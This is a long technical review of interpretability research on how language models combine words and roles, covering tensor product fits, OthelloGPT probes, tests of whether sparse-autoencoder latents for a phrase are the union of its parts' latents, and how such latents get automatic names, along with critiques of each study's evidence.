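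The researchers then studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. They looked at the activation on the full stop at the end of a sentence, because it can contain information about everything before it. They trained a separate decoder to write out the sentence from this activation alone. The decoder was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and it usually reproduced more than half of the more complex sentences word for word.

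With subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoder was still right on every simple sentence when given the tensor product instead of the real activation. But the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so a code for position would work equally well. On the complex sentences, which separate the two possibilities, position roles did better than grammatical ones, even when the researchers trained the decoder to output a parse of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to record mostly word order.

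On the complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the tensor products than with the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it reproduced 96% of the sentences from the tensor products and 71% from the real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's encoding follows this structure only approximately and that the formula gives a cleaner version of it. That is plausible, but some of what the formula leaves out could be useful to the language model. The experiment can't show whether it is, because the decoder was not part of the language model.

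### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by using GPT-OSS itself to produce the answers. They gave it six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three that involved rewriting a sentence. They replaced the activations in every layer for all the parts of the input that varied between problems, then let the model continue.

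The roles that worked best were specific to each task. They were based on the assumption that each token's activation contains information about every earlier token, in a role that depends on both tokens' positions. For example, the activation on an adjective describing the object would contain the subject noun in the role "subject noun, as recorded on the object's adjective". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

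The formula also predicts how to change a single role. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", which GPT-OSS has to put into the present tense. To move the adjective, we subtract the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and add the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". The researchers made the change in every activation that, according to the formula, contained the adjective. These are some of their results:

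| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Moving a letter from one list to another in code | 95.0% |
| Moving an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Moving a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Moving a relative clause | 95.8% |

Across 31 kinds of change, including some that replaced a word without changing its role, the average success rate was 90.3%. These experiments support a causal claim, because GPT-OSS itself produced the altered answers. In a further experiment with two of the sentence tasks, changes that followed sentence structure worked well, while changes that followed only word order usually failed. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use grammatical roles in these tasks, even though the full stop mostly records word order.

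The researchers also made the same changes to the activations of the affected words alone. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. This suggests that a word's identity is recorded mostly on its own token, while its role is recorded across many tokens. An analysis of one token at a time could therefore miss much of the information about roles.

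### Squares and colours in Othello

A board game offers a simpler test because we know its complete structure in advance. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. It only has to predict legal moves, but earlier studies found that its activations also encode the board position. A linear probe can classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc. This gives three directions per square, or 192 in total.

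Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that treats squares as roles and the three states as fillers. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for a state on a square is

score = rᵀ B f

This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It identified the states with 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probe, but has 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

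Much of that saving comes from redundancy in the linear probe rather than from structure that the squares share. Adding the same amount to all three of a square's scores doesn't change which state the linear probe predicts, so two directions per square would be enough. That would reduce the linear probe to 65,536 parameters, and the factored probe is only about 14% smaller than that.

Lee and colleagues also compressed the 192 directions to the same size with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that makes no assumptions about squares or states. The compressed probe was only 85% accurate. They conclude that the factored probe found more structure than this kind of compression can. However, the comparison favours the factored probe, because they trained it at its final size, whereas the decomposition shrank a probe that was already trained.

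We can recover the 192 linear directions from the factored probe by combining each square's vector with each state's vector and mapping the result back into the activation space. With 64 numbers for each square, the recovered directions match the originals almost perfectly, but a probe of that size can store every square separately. With 56 numbers, the recovered directions are still very similar to the originals.

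The square vectors give better evidence of shared structure. In the probe with 52 numbers per square, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The researchers repeated the analysis on artificial activations that had the same board positions but a random vector for every combination of square and state, and this figure fell to 24%. The probe's design and the game positions therefore produce some of this geometry, but OthelloGPT's activations add to it.

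Lee and colleagues also edited the model's internal representation of individual squares. Edits based on the linear probe and on the factored probe both produced the right new set of legal moves almost every time, so this test doesn't favour either description. They say they are not claiming that OthelloGPT represents the board as a tensor product.

### One feature for each word and role

Many of these results have a simpler explanation. A model could have one feature for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", with unrelated directions. "Cats chase dogs" would then be a sum of separate features, as in the ordinary bag of features, and the features themselves would specify the roles.

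If so, co-activation could reveal roles. The two sentences about cats and dogs would activate different latents, so their signatures would differ. In simple sentences, two "subject" latents would never be active together, whereas "subject" and "object" latents often would. Each role would therefore appear in a table of co-activation counts as a group of mutually exclusive latents. As with a single "subject" latent, co-activation would not be enough for sentences with several verbs, such as "Cats chase dogs and foxes chase hens", because the active latents wouldn't show which subject goes with which object.

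A model with a separate feature for every pair of word and role would have to learn each pair separately, including pairs that rarely occur in its training text. This is a stronger objection to such features than the one McCoy and colleagues give. They think such features are unlikely because a model would need a huge number of them, but the number of pairs is only the number of words times the number of roles, and superposition could make room for that many.

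A good tensor product fit can't rule this explanation out. For the simple sentences, McCoy and colleagues used 96 words and three roles, and gave each word and each role a vector of 100 numbers. These vectors are large enough for W to assign an unrelated direction to every word-role pair. Likewise, in Othello, the factored probe still had 99% accuracy on the artificial activations that used a separate random vector for every combination of square and state.

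To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, no list they used for fitting had the letter C in third place. If the network combines C and "third" by a general rule, the formula can work out the direction for that pair from C in other places and other letters in third place. It can't do this if the pair has its own unrelated direction. The researchers checked this on networks they had built by hand, and the formula predicted the missing pairs only when the network combined letters and places by a general rule.

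They compared the results with a generous baseline. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, someone who knows which letters are left over could place them all correctly by luck one time in 3! = 6. The formula did much better than this baseline on the full stops of all seven language models. When there were several unfamiliar pairs, it also did much better on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, all except arithmetic. This is good evidence for a shared code in most of the cases they tested, although the models could also have separate features for some pairs.

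A shared code can still produce a separate latent for each pair of word and role. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* by building SAEs directly from fitted tensor products. The encoder for the latent "actor as subject" unbinds the subject role and measures how closely the result matches "actor". The decoder is calculated from the encoders, so neither needs the usual SAE training.

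They compared these SAEs with ordinary ones that keep the K largest latent values, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". "Detection" in the table is the chance that the latent for a word–role pair is more active on a sentence with that pair than on one without it. "Rebuilt" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Model | Ordinary SAE, detection | Built SAE, detection | Ordinary SAE, rebuilt | Built SAE, rebuilt |
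|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.1% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The comparison is uneven because the fitted tensor products, unlike the ordinary SAEs, use information about which word fills each role. The sentences also all followed one template, with 77 nouns and five verbs, so an SAE trained on ordinary text might learn very different latents. But the results show that we could expect latents for word–role pairs from a model that binds words to roles systematically, so finding them is not evidence that the model stores each pair separately.

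Zhang and McCoy also derive linear probes, vector analogies and activation patching from tensor products. Some of these derivations would work equally well for separate features. For example, with number sequences in place of sentences, the tensor product account predicts

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

The analogy holds because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in the second place. But the same terms cancel if "5 in second place" is a separate feature with an arbitrary direction, so this kind of analogy can't distinguish the two accounts.

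The directions of the latents could show whether a model combines words and roles systematically. If it does, one matrix should turn each word's "subject" direction into its "object" direction, even for words that researchers didn't use to find the matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas propose this kind of test for echo features. Co-activation counts contain no information about directions, so they can show which pairs occur together but not whether the pairs share a code.

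### From a good fit to the model's own code

Even when a shared code is the best explanation, a good fit doesn't show which code the model uses. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted includes nearly all the proposed ways of binding vectors by multiplication as special cases, so it would fit whichever of them a model used. The fitted roles can also be more detailed than the model's own. If a network recorded only positions counted from the left, roles based on counting from both ends would still fit it perfectly, because fitting could remove the effect of the second count. To find out which distinctions the network records, we would have to simplify the roles until the fit got worse, which McCoy and colleagues did not do.

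A fit can also preserve a model's answers while missing much of the variation in its activations. Zhang and McCoy found that tensor products accounted for more than 90% of that variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors. For ordinary language models, they report only that the figure was above 60%. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, and some may be information that their experiments, which used simple sentences, didn't test.

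The edits to GPT-OSS are stronger evidence than a good fit because they show that the model's answers depend on the roles in the way the formula predicts. They don't show how the model creates or uses these activations. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that it calculates outer products, and ordinary attention heads might produce the same result with a matrix for each slot. The evidence also comes from artificial problems in which the researchers already knew the roles. Results from other kinds of model have been mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study that found little sign of such codes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

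The tests with missing pairs also don't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about systematicity, because McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out of only the data they used to fit the formula. The networks could still have seen those pairs in training, and a network might use a systematic code only for combinations it has already seen. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the "king" and "queen" analogy in word2vec. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector into the right place. They also cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

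## Whether the features of a phrase contain the features of its parts

Phrases such as "yellow shovel" are an easier test of how a model combines words than sentences with a subject and an object, because it's clear which word describes which. If activations are bags of features, the phrase should have the features of "shovel" plus those of "yellow". Bolik and colleagues applied this idea to SAE latents and predicted that the signature of "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of the signatures of "shovel" and "yellow". We call this the union hypothesis. Under it, the latents for "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

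In real models, adding an adjective often deactivates a large share of the noun's latents. This counts against the union hypothesis, but adding a word also changes other things, and we shouldn't always expect a union.

### Measuring the change

Suppose "shovel" activates 10 latents and "yellow" activates 5 others, while "yellow shovel" activates all 5 of the "yellow" latents but only 6 of the "shovel" latents.

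| Measure | Result | If the union held exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rate: share of the noun's latents that disappear | 4/10 = 40% | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap of "shovel" and "yellow shovel" | 6/15 = 0.40 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Recall: share of the expected latents that appear | 11/15 = 0.73 | 1 |
| Precision: share of the phrase's latents that we expected | 11/11 = 1 | 1 |

New latents lower the Jaccard overlap with the noun, so it is below 1 even when the hypothesis is exactly true. The lost rate avoids this problem by ignoring new latents, but it therefore tests only half of the hypothesis. The lost rate would be the same even if the 5 new latents had nothing to do with yellow.

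### A toy model in which the union holds

Bolik and colleagues first checked whether an SAE can satisfy the union hypothesis. They built artificial activations in 50 dimensions by adding up nearly perpendicular feature directions. They used up to 100 features, each independently present 20% of the time. They trained SAEs on these activations and compared the signature of a pair of features with the union of the two features' separate signatures. Recall, precision and Jaccard overlap were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The narrowest SAEs tended to lose expected latents rather than add unexpected ones, which the researchers suspect is due to hedging.

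The result also held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, provided the SAE was wide enough. Some SAEs were wide enough even with fewer latents than features. A third version took its feature directions from the dictionary of a real SAE. Its scores were worst for SAEs with about 200 latents and recovered in wider ones.

High scores don't prove that an SAE has found the features. An SAE that activated the same latents on every input would score perfectly on all three measures, and Bolik and colleagues give a similar warning about their narrowest SAEs. The artificial activations were also far from sparse in training, with about 1,000 of the 5,000 features present at once, whereas the test used only one or two. The toy model shows that an SAE can preserve the union when the activations are sums, but it can't show whether a language model's activations for phrases are sums.

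### Adding adjectives to nouns

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun and add as many as five adjectives, mostly for colour, condition and size. They put each phrase into the template "This is a … ." and compared the latents active on the noun. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

The lost rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in later ones. Going from one adjective to five raised it by roughly 20 percentage points. When the researchers compared each phrase with the next longer one, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. They suggest that the model treats a described object differently from a bare noun, and that further adjectives change less.

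Some latents may disappear simply because the first adjective replaces "a" as the word before the noun. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many latents in GPT-2 Small mostly rebuild common pairs of tokens. A latent for "a" followed by a noun would disappear from "yellow shovel" without any change in how the model represents shovels. Each adjective also moves the noun further from the start of the text, which could affect latents that depend on position. A useful baseline would be the lost rate between "This is a shovel" and "This is my shovel", where the noun has the same position and gains no new property. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 20–60% comes from adding a property.

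### Where the lost latents went

Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to the activations of all earlier layers to find out whether the lost latents had been active there. In the smallest Gemma model, the share that had been active was low in the first layers, rose to roughly 60% in the middle and then fell. It was about 40% in Llama and 80% in Mistral, though Mistral had SAEs for only a few layers. In the Gemma models, the lost latents that had been active earlier had usually been active on the noun itself.

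The researchers conclude that the model still uses many of the lost latents. The evidence doesn't establish this, because activity in an earlier layer doesn't show that a later layer uses the information. An SAE may also give inaccurate results on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on.

They then looked at each lost latent's measurement before the SAE applies its threshold. If a latent's threshold is 2 and its measurement falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the signature changes even though the activation has barely changed. They classed a measurement as "near zero" if it lay between minus the threshold and the threshold, and as "negative" if it was below that range. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were negative. The signature therefore exaggerates some of the change. But a latent that fell from 10 to −1.9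 would also count as near zero, so the 80% is not limited to latents that narrowly missed their threshold.

Llama showed a broadly similar pattern, but Mistral and GPT-2 Small did not. In Mistral, almost all of these latents were negative. Its SAEs have no learned threshold, so the researchers set the limit at 0.1 by hand and counted any measurement below −0.1 as negative. In GPT-2 Small, few of the lost latents were near zero or negative, so most must have been clearly positive. This is possible because GPT-2's SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, and stronger latents seem to have displaced them.

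### Interference and absorption as causes

Interference could explain the losses, because latent directions overlap. Adding "yellow" might lower the measurement for a shovel latent even if the model still represents the shovel in full. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation, each mixture scaled to the length of the activation. When all the weights were positive, the Gemma models lost latents at rates similar to those for real phrases in some early and middle layers, but the losses grew in later layers only with real adjectives. In the other models, the random mixtures caused heavy losses whatever the signs of the weights. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but does not fully explain them.

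That seems right, but the similar rates in some layers are weak evidence even for a contribution. The researchers chose the mixture's length, and a mixture as long as the activation is a large change. A fairer test would add a direction for "yellow", scaled to the change the word causes.

Absorption would explain the losses if a specific latent, say for painted tools, replaced more general ones. Gemma's SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations with only the first part of their dictionary as well as with all of it. This encourages them to keep general latents and is known to reduce absorption. If absorption were the main cause, the Gemma models should have lost noticeably fewer latents than the others, but the trends were broadly similar. However, only the Gemma models had Matryoshka SAEs, so the comparison changes both the model and the type of SAE.

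The researchers also used a language model to describe each latent and predict from the description where the latent would be active. Its predictions tended to be slightly less accurate for lost latents than for surviving ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

### Whether a union is the right expectation

Under the union hypothesis, an adjective adds a property to an otherwise unchanged object, but many adjectives also change or remove properties. A fake diamond isn't a diamond, so "fake diamond" ought to lose some of the latents for "diamond". A small elephant is larger than most things we call small, so the latents for "small" in "small coin" may not activate on "small elephant". Even a colour can remove a property, since "banana" alone may activate a latent for yellow that shouldn't activate on "green banana". Bolik and colleagues chose adjectives compatible with their nouns,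 which should have excluded cases like "fake", but their set includes adjectives for size, and a colour can conflict with the one the model associates with an object.

The activation on a noun also has to help the model predict the next word. The likely continuations of "This is a shovel" and "This is a rusty old shovel" differ, so some latents should change even if the model represents the same object. The higher losses in later layers fit this explanation, since those layers are closer to the output. The fixed template keeps the other words the same, but the design doesn't exclude this explanation because the researchers don't separate latents that describe the object from latents that help predict what follows.

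The third objection is that some SAEs keep a fixed number of latents for each token. If an SAE always keeps exactly 10, "shovel" and "yellow shovel" each have 10, so every new latent displaces an old one. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that such SAEs can't satisfy the union hypothesis, and their results for GPT-2 Small are therefore not a test of it. The SAEs for Gemma and Mistral can activate more latents on one token than on another, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

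The experiment therefore shows that we can't treat a signature as a list of an object's properties to which an adjective adds one more. The model's own features may still combine by addition, because the losses could come from features unrelated to the object or from the SAE.

### Human categories and typicality

If signatures were lists of properties, similar things should have similar signatures. Bolik and colleagues tested this too, building on *From Tokens to Thoughts*, a 2026 study by Chen Shani and colleagues. That study had compared language models with human judgements from classic psychology experiments, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Words from the same human category broadly grouped together by the cosine similarity of their vectors, but the similarities hardly reflected which members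 people found typical.

Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Jaccard overlap of signatures. They grouped the words by similarity and scored the groups against the human categories on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. At the best layer, the original activations scored 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.30 for the best SAE. In GPT-2 Small, the scores were 0.30 and 0.22. In three of the five Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than the activations, but it was selected from six SAEs per model.

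To test typicality, they ranked each category's members by similarity to the category's name. The correlations with human rankings varied around zero for most categories, whether they measured similarity with activations or signatures. The signature rankings agreed much better with rankings from the same layer's activations than with human rankings. The SAE had therefore mostly preserved the model's similarities without making them more like human ones.

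This doesn't show that models lack information about typicality, because a single direction for "bird" could still score robins above penguins. A comparison of whole signatures gives every active latent the same weight, including latents unrelated to birds. For example, "crane" may activate latents for building sites.

### Predicting a phrase's vector from its parts

Other studies measure composition without an SAE. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tried to predict a phrase's vector x from the vectors a and b of its two parts:

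x ≈ α₁a + α₂b + β

The two weights and the constant vector β are the same for every phrase. The researchers fitted them on 823,000 phrases for BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. In most cases this formula did at least as well as a small neural network. For BERT, the right part of the phrase had a larger weight (20) than the left (12).

A phrase's vector can be predictable from its parts' vectors even if the model hasn't combined the parts' meanings. Liu and Neubig represented each phrase in two ways, by the vector of a single token and by the average of its token vectors. The average for a long phrase will be close to a weighted average of its parts' averages, whatever the phrase means. Longer phrases were indeed easier to predict with the averages, but there was no consistent trend with the single-token vectors.

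Three people also rated how far the meanings of about 1,000 phrases came from their parts. The phrases included idioms, such as "gravy train", and ordinary phrases with the same grammar and a similar frequency. If the vectors reflected meaning, the formula should work worse for idioms. But the correlation between its accuracy and the human ratings was at most 0.19, and near zero for several models. Given an idiom and a matching ordinary phrase, the best model's vectors identified the idiom 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These models are old, so current ones may do better. The study still shows why we need to know which phrases shouldn't decompose. Finding all the latents for "gravy" in "gravy train" would support the union hypothesis, but it would also suggest that the model had misrepresented the phrase's meaning.

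In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre", and averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 averages. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the remaining averages, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to predict its average.

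New combinations are fairly predictable from sums. With SBERT, a model designed to produce sentence vectors, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the real vectors, compared with 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the concept labels. The right combination was among the five closest to the prediction in 59% of cases, compared with 4% after shuffling. For Llama 2 7B, the average similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.82 after shuffling, and the right combination was among the five closest in 52% of cases, compared with 5%.

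However, much of this may come from shared words. The researchers ran the same test on BERT at several stages of training. Before any training, the right combination was among the five closest in 44% of cases, the same as after a million training steps. An untrained network has learned nothing about film genres, but its output still depends on the words in the sentence, and questions about genre tend to use similar words.

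Guo and colleagues also report that composition declines in SBERT's last layer, but the evidence for this is weak. The cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78, but with shuffled labels it falls more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over shuffling grows. The share of correct combinations among the five closest falls only from 62% to 59%.

### Combining concepts as sets of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes a concept by its attributes, each with a direction and a threshold. "Bird" might require a high score for "can fly", and "predator" a high score for "hunts". The paper calls the intersection of two concepts their meet. The meet of "bird" and "predator" contains the animals that satisfy both requirements, so it has the *union* of the two concepts' attributes, as the union hypothesis predicts for a phrase.

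The directions captured many attributes reasonably well. In Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered the attribute labels for animals with an average F1 of 82.5%, compared with about 45% for random directions. For events, the average F1 was 71.5%. GPT-4o produced the labels, so the test partly measures agreement between two language models.

The evidence about intersections is less convincing. For each attribute, the paper gives the combined concept the smaller of its parts' two scores. Suppose "bird" scores 1 for flying and 0 for hunting, and "predator" scores 0 for flying and 1 for hunting. The combined concept, "bird of prey", then scores 0 for both, although it should score 1 for both. Taking the minimum keeps only the attributes that the concepts share, rather than the union of their attributes.

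The method ranked the correct intersections higher than two baselines did, on 200 pairs of concepts from each of five subject areas. But for "horse" and "zebra", its top candidates included "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra. The results look more like a list of similar words than an intersection. The concepts were also existing dictionary entries, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can build a new phrase from its parts.

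### Whether one layer combines the parts

A phrase's meaning may also be spread over several tokens. In "yellow shovel", later layers can get "yellow" from its own token, so the noun's activation doesn't have to contain it. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested whether models combine tokens into words or phrases at a particular layer. They replaced the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, such as their average. If the model had already formed a stable representation of the whole word or phrase, this should do little harm to its performance.

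They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym and giving a more general term. They used only questions that a model had originally answered correctly. The table shows how far Llama 3 8B's accuracy on definitions fell when they merged the tokens of each word.

| Depth in the model | Average of the tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
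| 1% | 25 points | 100 points |
| 25% | 6 points | 95 points |
| 75% | 3 points | 60 points |
| 100% | 2 points | 8 points |

Aljaafari and colleagues found that keeping only the last token of each word greatly reduced performance until late in the model, so the last token doesn't contain everything the model needs from the word. This is a problem for any method that looks for the features of a word or phrase in one place. Merging whole phrases also reduced performance sharply, especially for synonyms and general terms. The researchers conclude that composition is spread across layers.

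Accuracy can also drop because later layers receive input unlike what they were trained on. Merging random groups of tokens instead of words helps test for this. At 25% depth in a fine-tuned Llama 3 3B, accuracy was 69% with words and 39% with random groups, so the grouping matters. But repeating the merged vector to keep the original number of tokens reduced accuracy to 3%, even though each vector still represented a whole word. Later layers are evidently very sensitive to the form of their input, so a model could have a good representation of a word or phrase and still fail this test.

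### Overlapping directions and failures

Interference may matter more for a model's answers than for its SAE latents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, use it to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. A model can recover overlapping features if few are active at once, but with noise, the error depends on how much the directions overlap. For a set of directions a₁, a₂ and so on, they calculate

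interference = the largest value, over i, of the average of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over all j

The average includes each direction's cosine with itself, which is 1. Two perpendicular directions therefore score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and two directions with a cosine of 0.6 score 0.8.

The researchers estimate the directions from examples of each concept alone. For a question in Spanish about the capital of Spain, they estimate directions for the fact from an English version of the question. For "Spanish", they use the directions in which activations for Spanish texts vary most. They first subtract the average activation for each type of prompt, because differences between prompt types would otherwise dominate the angles.

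Lu and colleagues tested the idea on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", by training small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Models that had seen more combinations developed directions closer to perpendicular. Each model was more likely to fail on commands with higher interference. They report the same pattern in existing language models for questions that require two facts and for facts recalled in different languages.

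The method can help locate likely errors before anyone writes test questions, although the researchers used a tenth of the examples to choose which layer to measure. It doesn't show that overlap *causes* the errors, because if a concept is rare in the training data, the model may both represent it poorly and have learned little about it. Moving two directions apart and checking whether the model's answers improve would be a more direct test.

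The same measure could help test whether interference causes the loss of latents in adjective–noun phrases. If it does, a noun should lose more latents when its directions overlap more with the adjective's. The experiments with random directions couldn't test this.

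## From an activation pattern to a claim about meaning

Whether "yellow shovel" has lost a feature of "shovel" depends partly on what the lost latents represent. An SAE only returns numbered directions, which a person or another language model has to name. They usually look for a description that fits the texts on which a latent is active, so naming also relies on co-occurrence. The resulting name can fit every text they checked and still be wrong about others.

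### How a latent gets its name

In the standard procedure, a researcher runs a large corpus through the model being studied and collects the passages that activate a latent most strongly. The researcher then prompts a language model to describe what these passages have in common. Another language model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and the description's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

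Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure for neurons in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations across tokens. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers moved to SAEs. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns rather than a good description.

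Later versions often use only a yes-or-no prediction of whether a text will activate the latent. This makes it easy to see what the score measures. Suppose a latent has the description "mentions of living rooms", and a corpus of a million texts divides as follows.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentions a living room | 500 | 500 |
| Text does not | 0 | 999,000 |

The description is right about every text that activates the latent, but the latent stays inactive on half of the texts that mention a living room. The phi coefficient between the latent's activity and the description, calculated as for two latents, is about 0.71. But a test can't use a million texts. If it uses 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that don't, the chance that any of the inactive ones mentions a living room is about 2.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect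 score.

### Latents that miss texts like their own examples

To find these missing cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. They then measured what they call the latent's sensitivity, the share of new passages that activated it.

They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent. If they had, a failure could have meant that the description was wrong rather than that the latent was unreliable. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

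The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents tested, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Most latents with good descriptions were therefore fairly reliable, but about 6% were not, despite their high scores. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between description score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

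Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were similar enough by showing people 62 of those that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones. The raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption could explain some of the drop, but sensitivity fell with width even in Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption.

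The averages exclude latents with too few examples and latents that often became inactive when the researchers shortened the examples to about 20 tokens. In the million-latent SAE, this removed 79% of the sample, so the results are weak evidence about rare latents or those that depend on a long context.

The test also requires less of a latent than most names imply. The new texts closely resemble the old ones, so a latent whose examples all mention weapons will be tested on more texts about weapons. It could be named "harmful requests" and get a perfect score even if it did not activate on requests for help with fraud.

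A latent for living rooms has this problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that identified sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. AUC is the chance that a text with the property scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", omits this dependence on language, and sensitivity tests based on English examples would probably not reveal the mistake.

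### Wrong names and accidental matches

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels to compare SAE latents with ordinary probes. For each dataset, they also found the single latent that best predicted the label and had GPT-4o describe it. The descriptions often matched the labels. For example, the best latent for whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, which a classifier can use just as well.

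In other cases they did not match. The latent that best predicted whether a place was in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues count this description as incorrect. It may be partly right, since a latent for Italian words could be most active on Italian surnames in lists of references. The high AUC doesn't prove that "Italy" is the right name either, because it was measured only on a dataset of places.

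The best latent for identifying headlines published while Barack Obama was president had an AUC of 0.782 and was described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". The description may well be right. Something about the numbers in the headlines presumably differed between periods, so the latent predicted the label without having anything to do with Obama. Naming latents after the labels they predict would have made this an Obama latent.

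The researchers traced one accidental match to its cause. A latent active mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts were more likely to end with a space. An ordinary logistic regression probe had picked up the same difference, so the problem is not specific to SAEs.

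When a latent's activity doesn't match a label, the label may be wrong. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it was also active on many sentences that a well-known dataset marked as grammatical. Many of these turned out to be ungrammatical. A quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong according to the majority vote of three language models, and the latent was more accurate on those examples than a probe trained on the original labels. Because the corrected labels came from language models, this result partly measures agreement between models. It is still a reason to read the examples where a latent and the labels differ before deciding that the latent has the wrong name.

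### Names that change with the texts

The name given to a neuron can depend on the choice of corpus. Suppose a neuron responds at strength 3 to dates and at strength 2 to place names. In a collection of history books, the strongest examples will all be dates. In travel reviews without dates, they will all be place names. Naming the neuron after either set of examples would be wrong, because it responds to both dates and place names.

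*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that individual neurons could seem to encode a single, simple concept when they actually encoded something far more complex, and that their activation patterns could differ from one dataset to another. Linear combinations of activations were misleading in the same way, so the problem affects directions as well as single neurons. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

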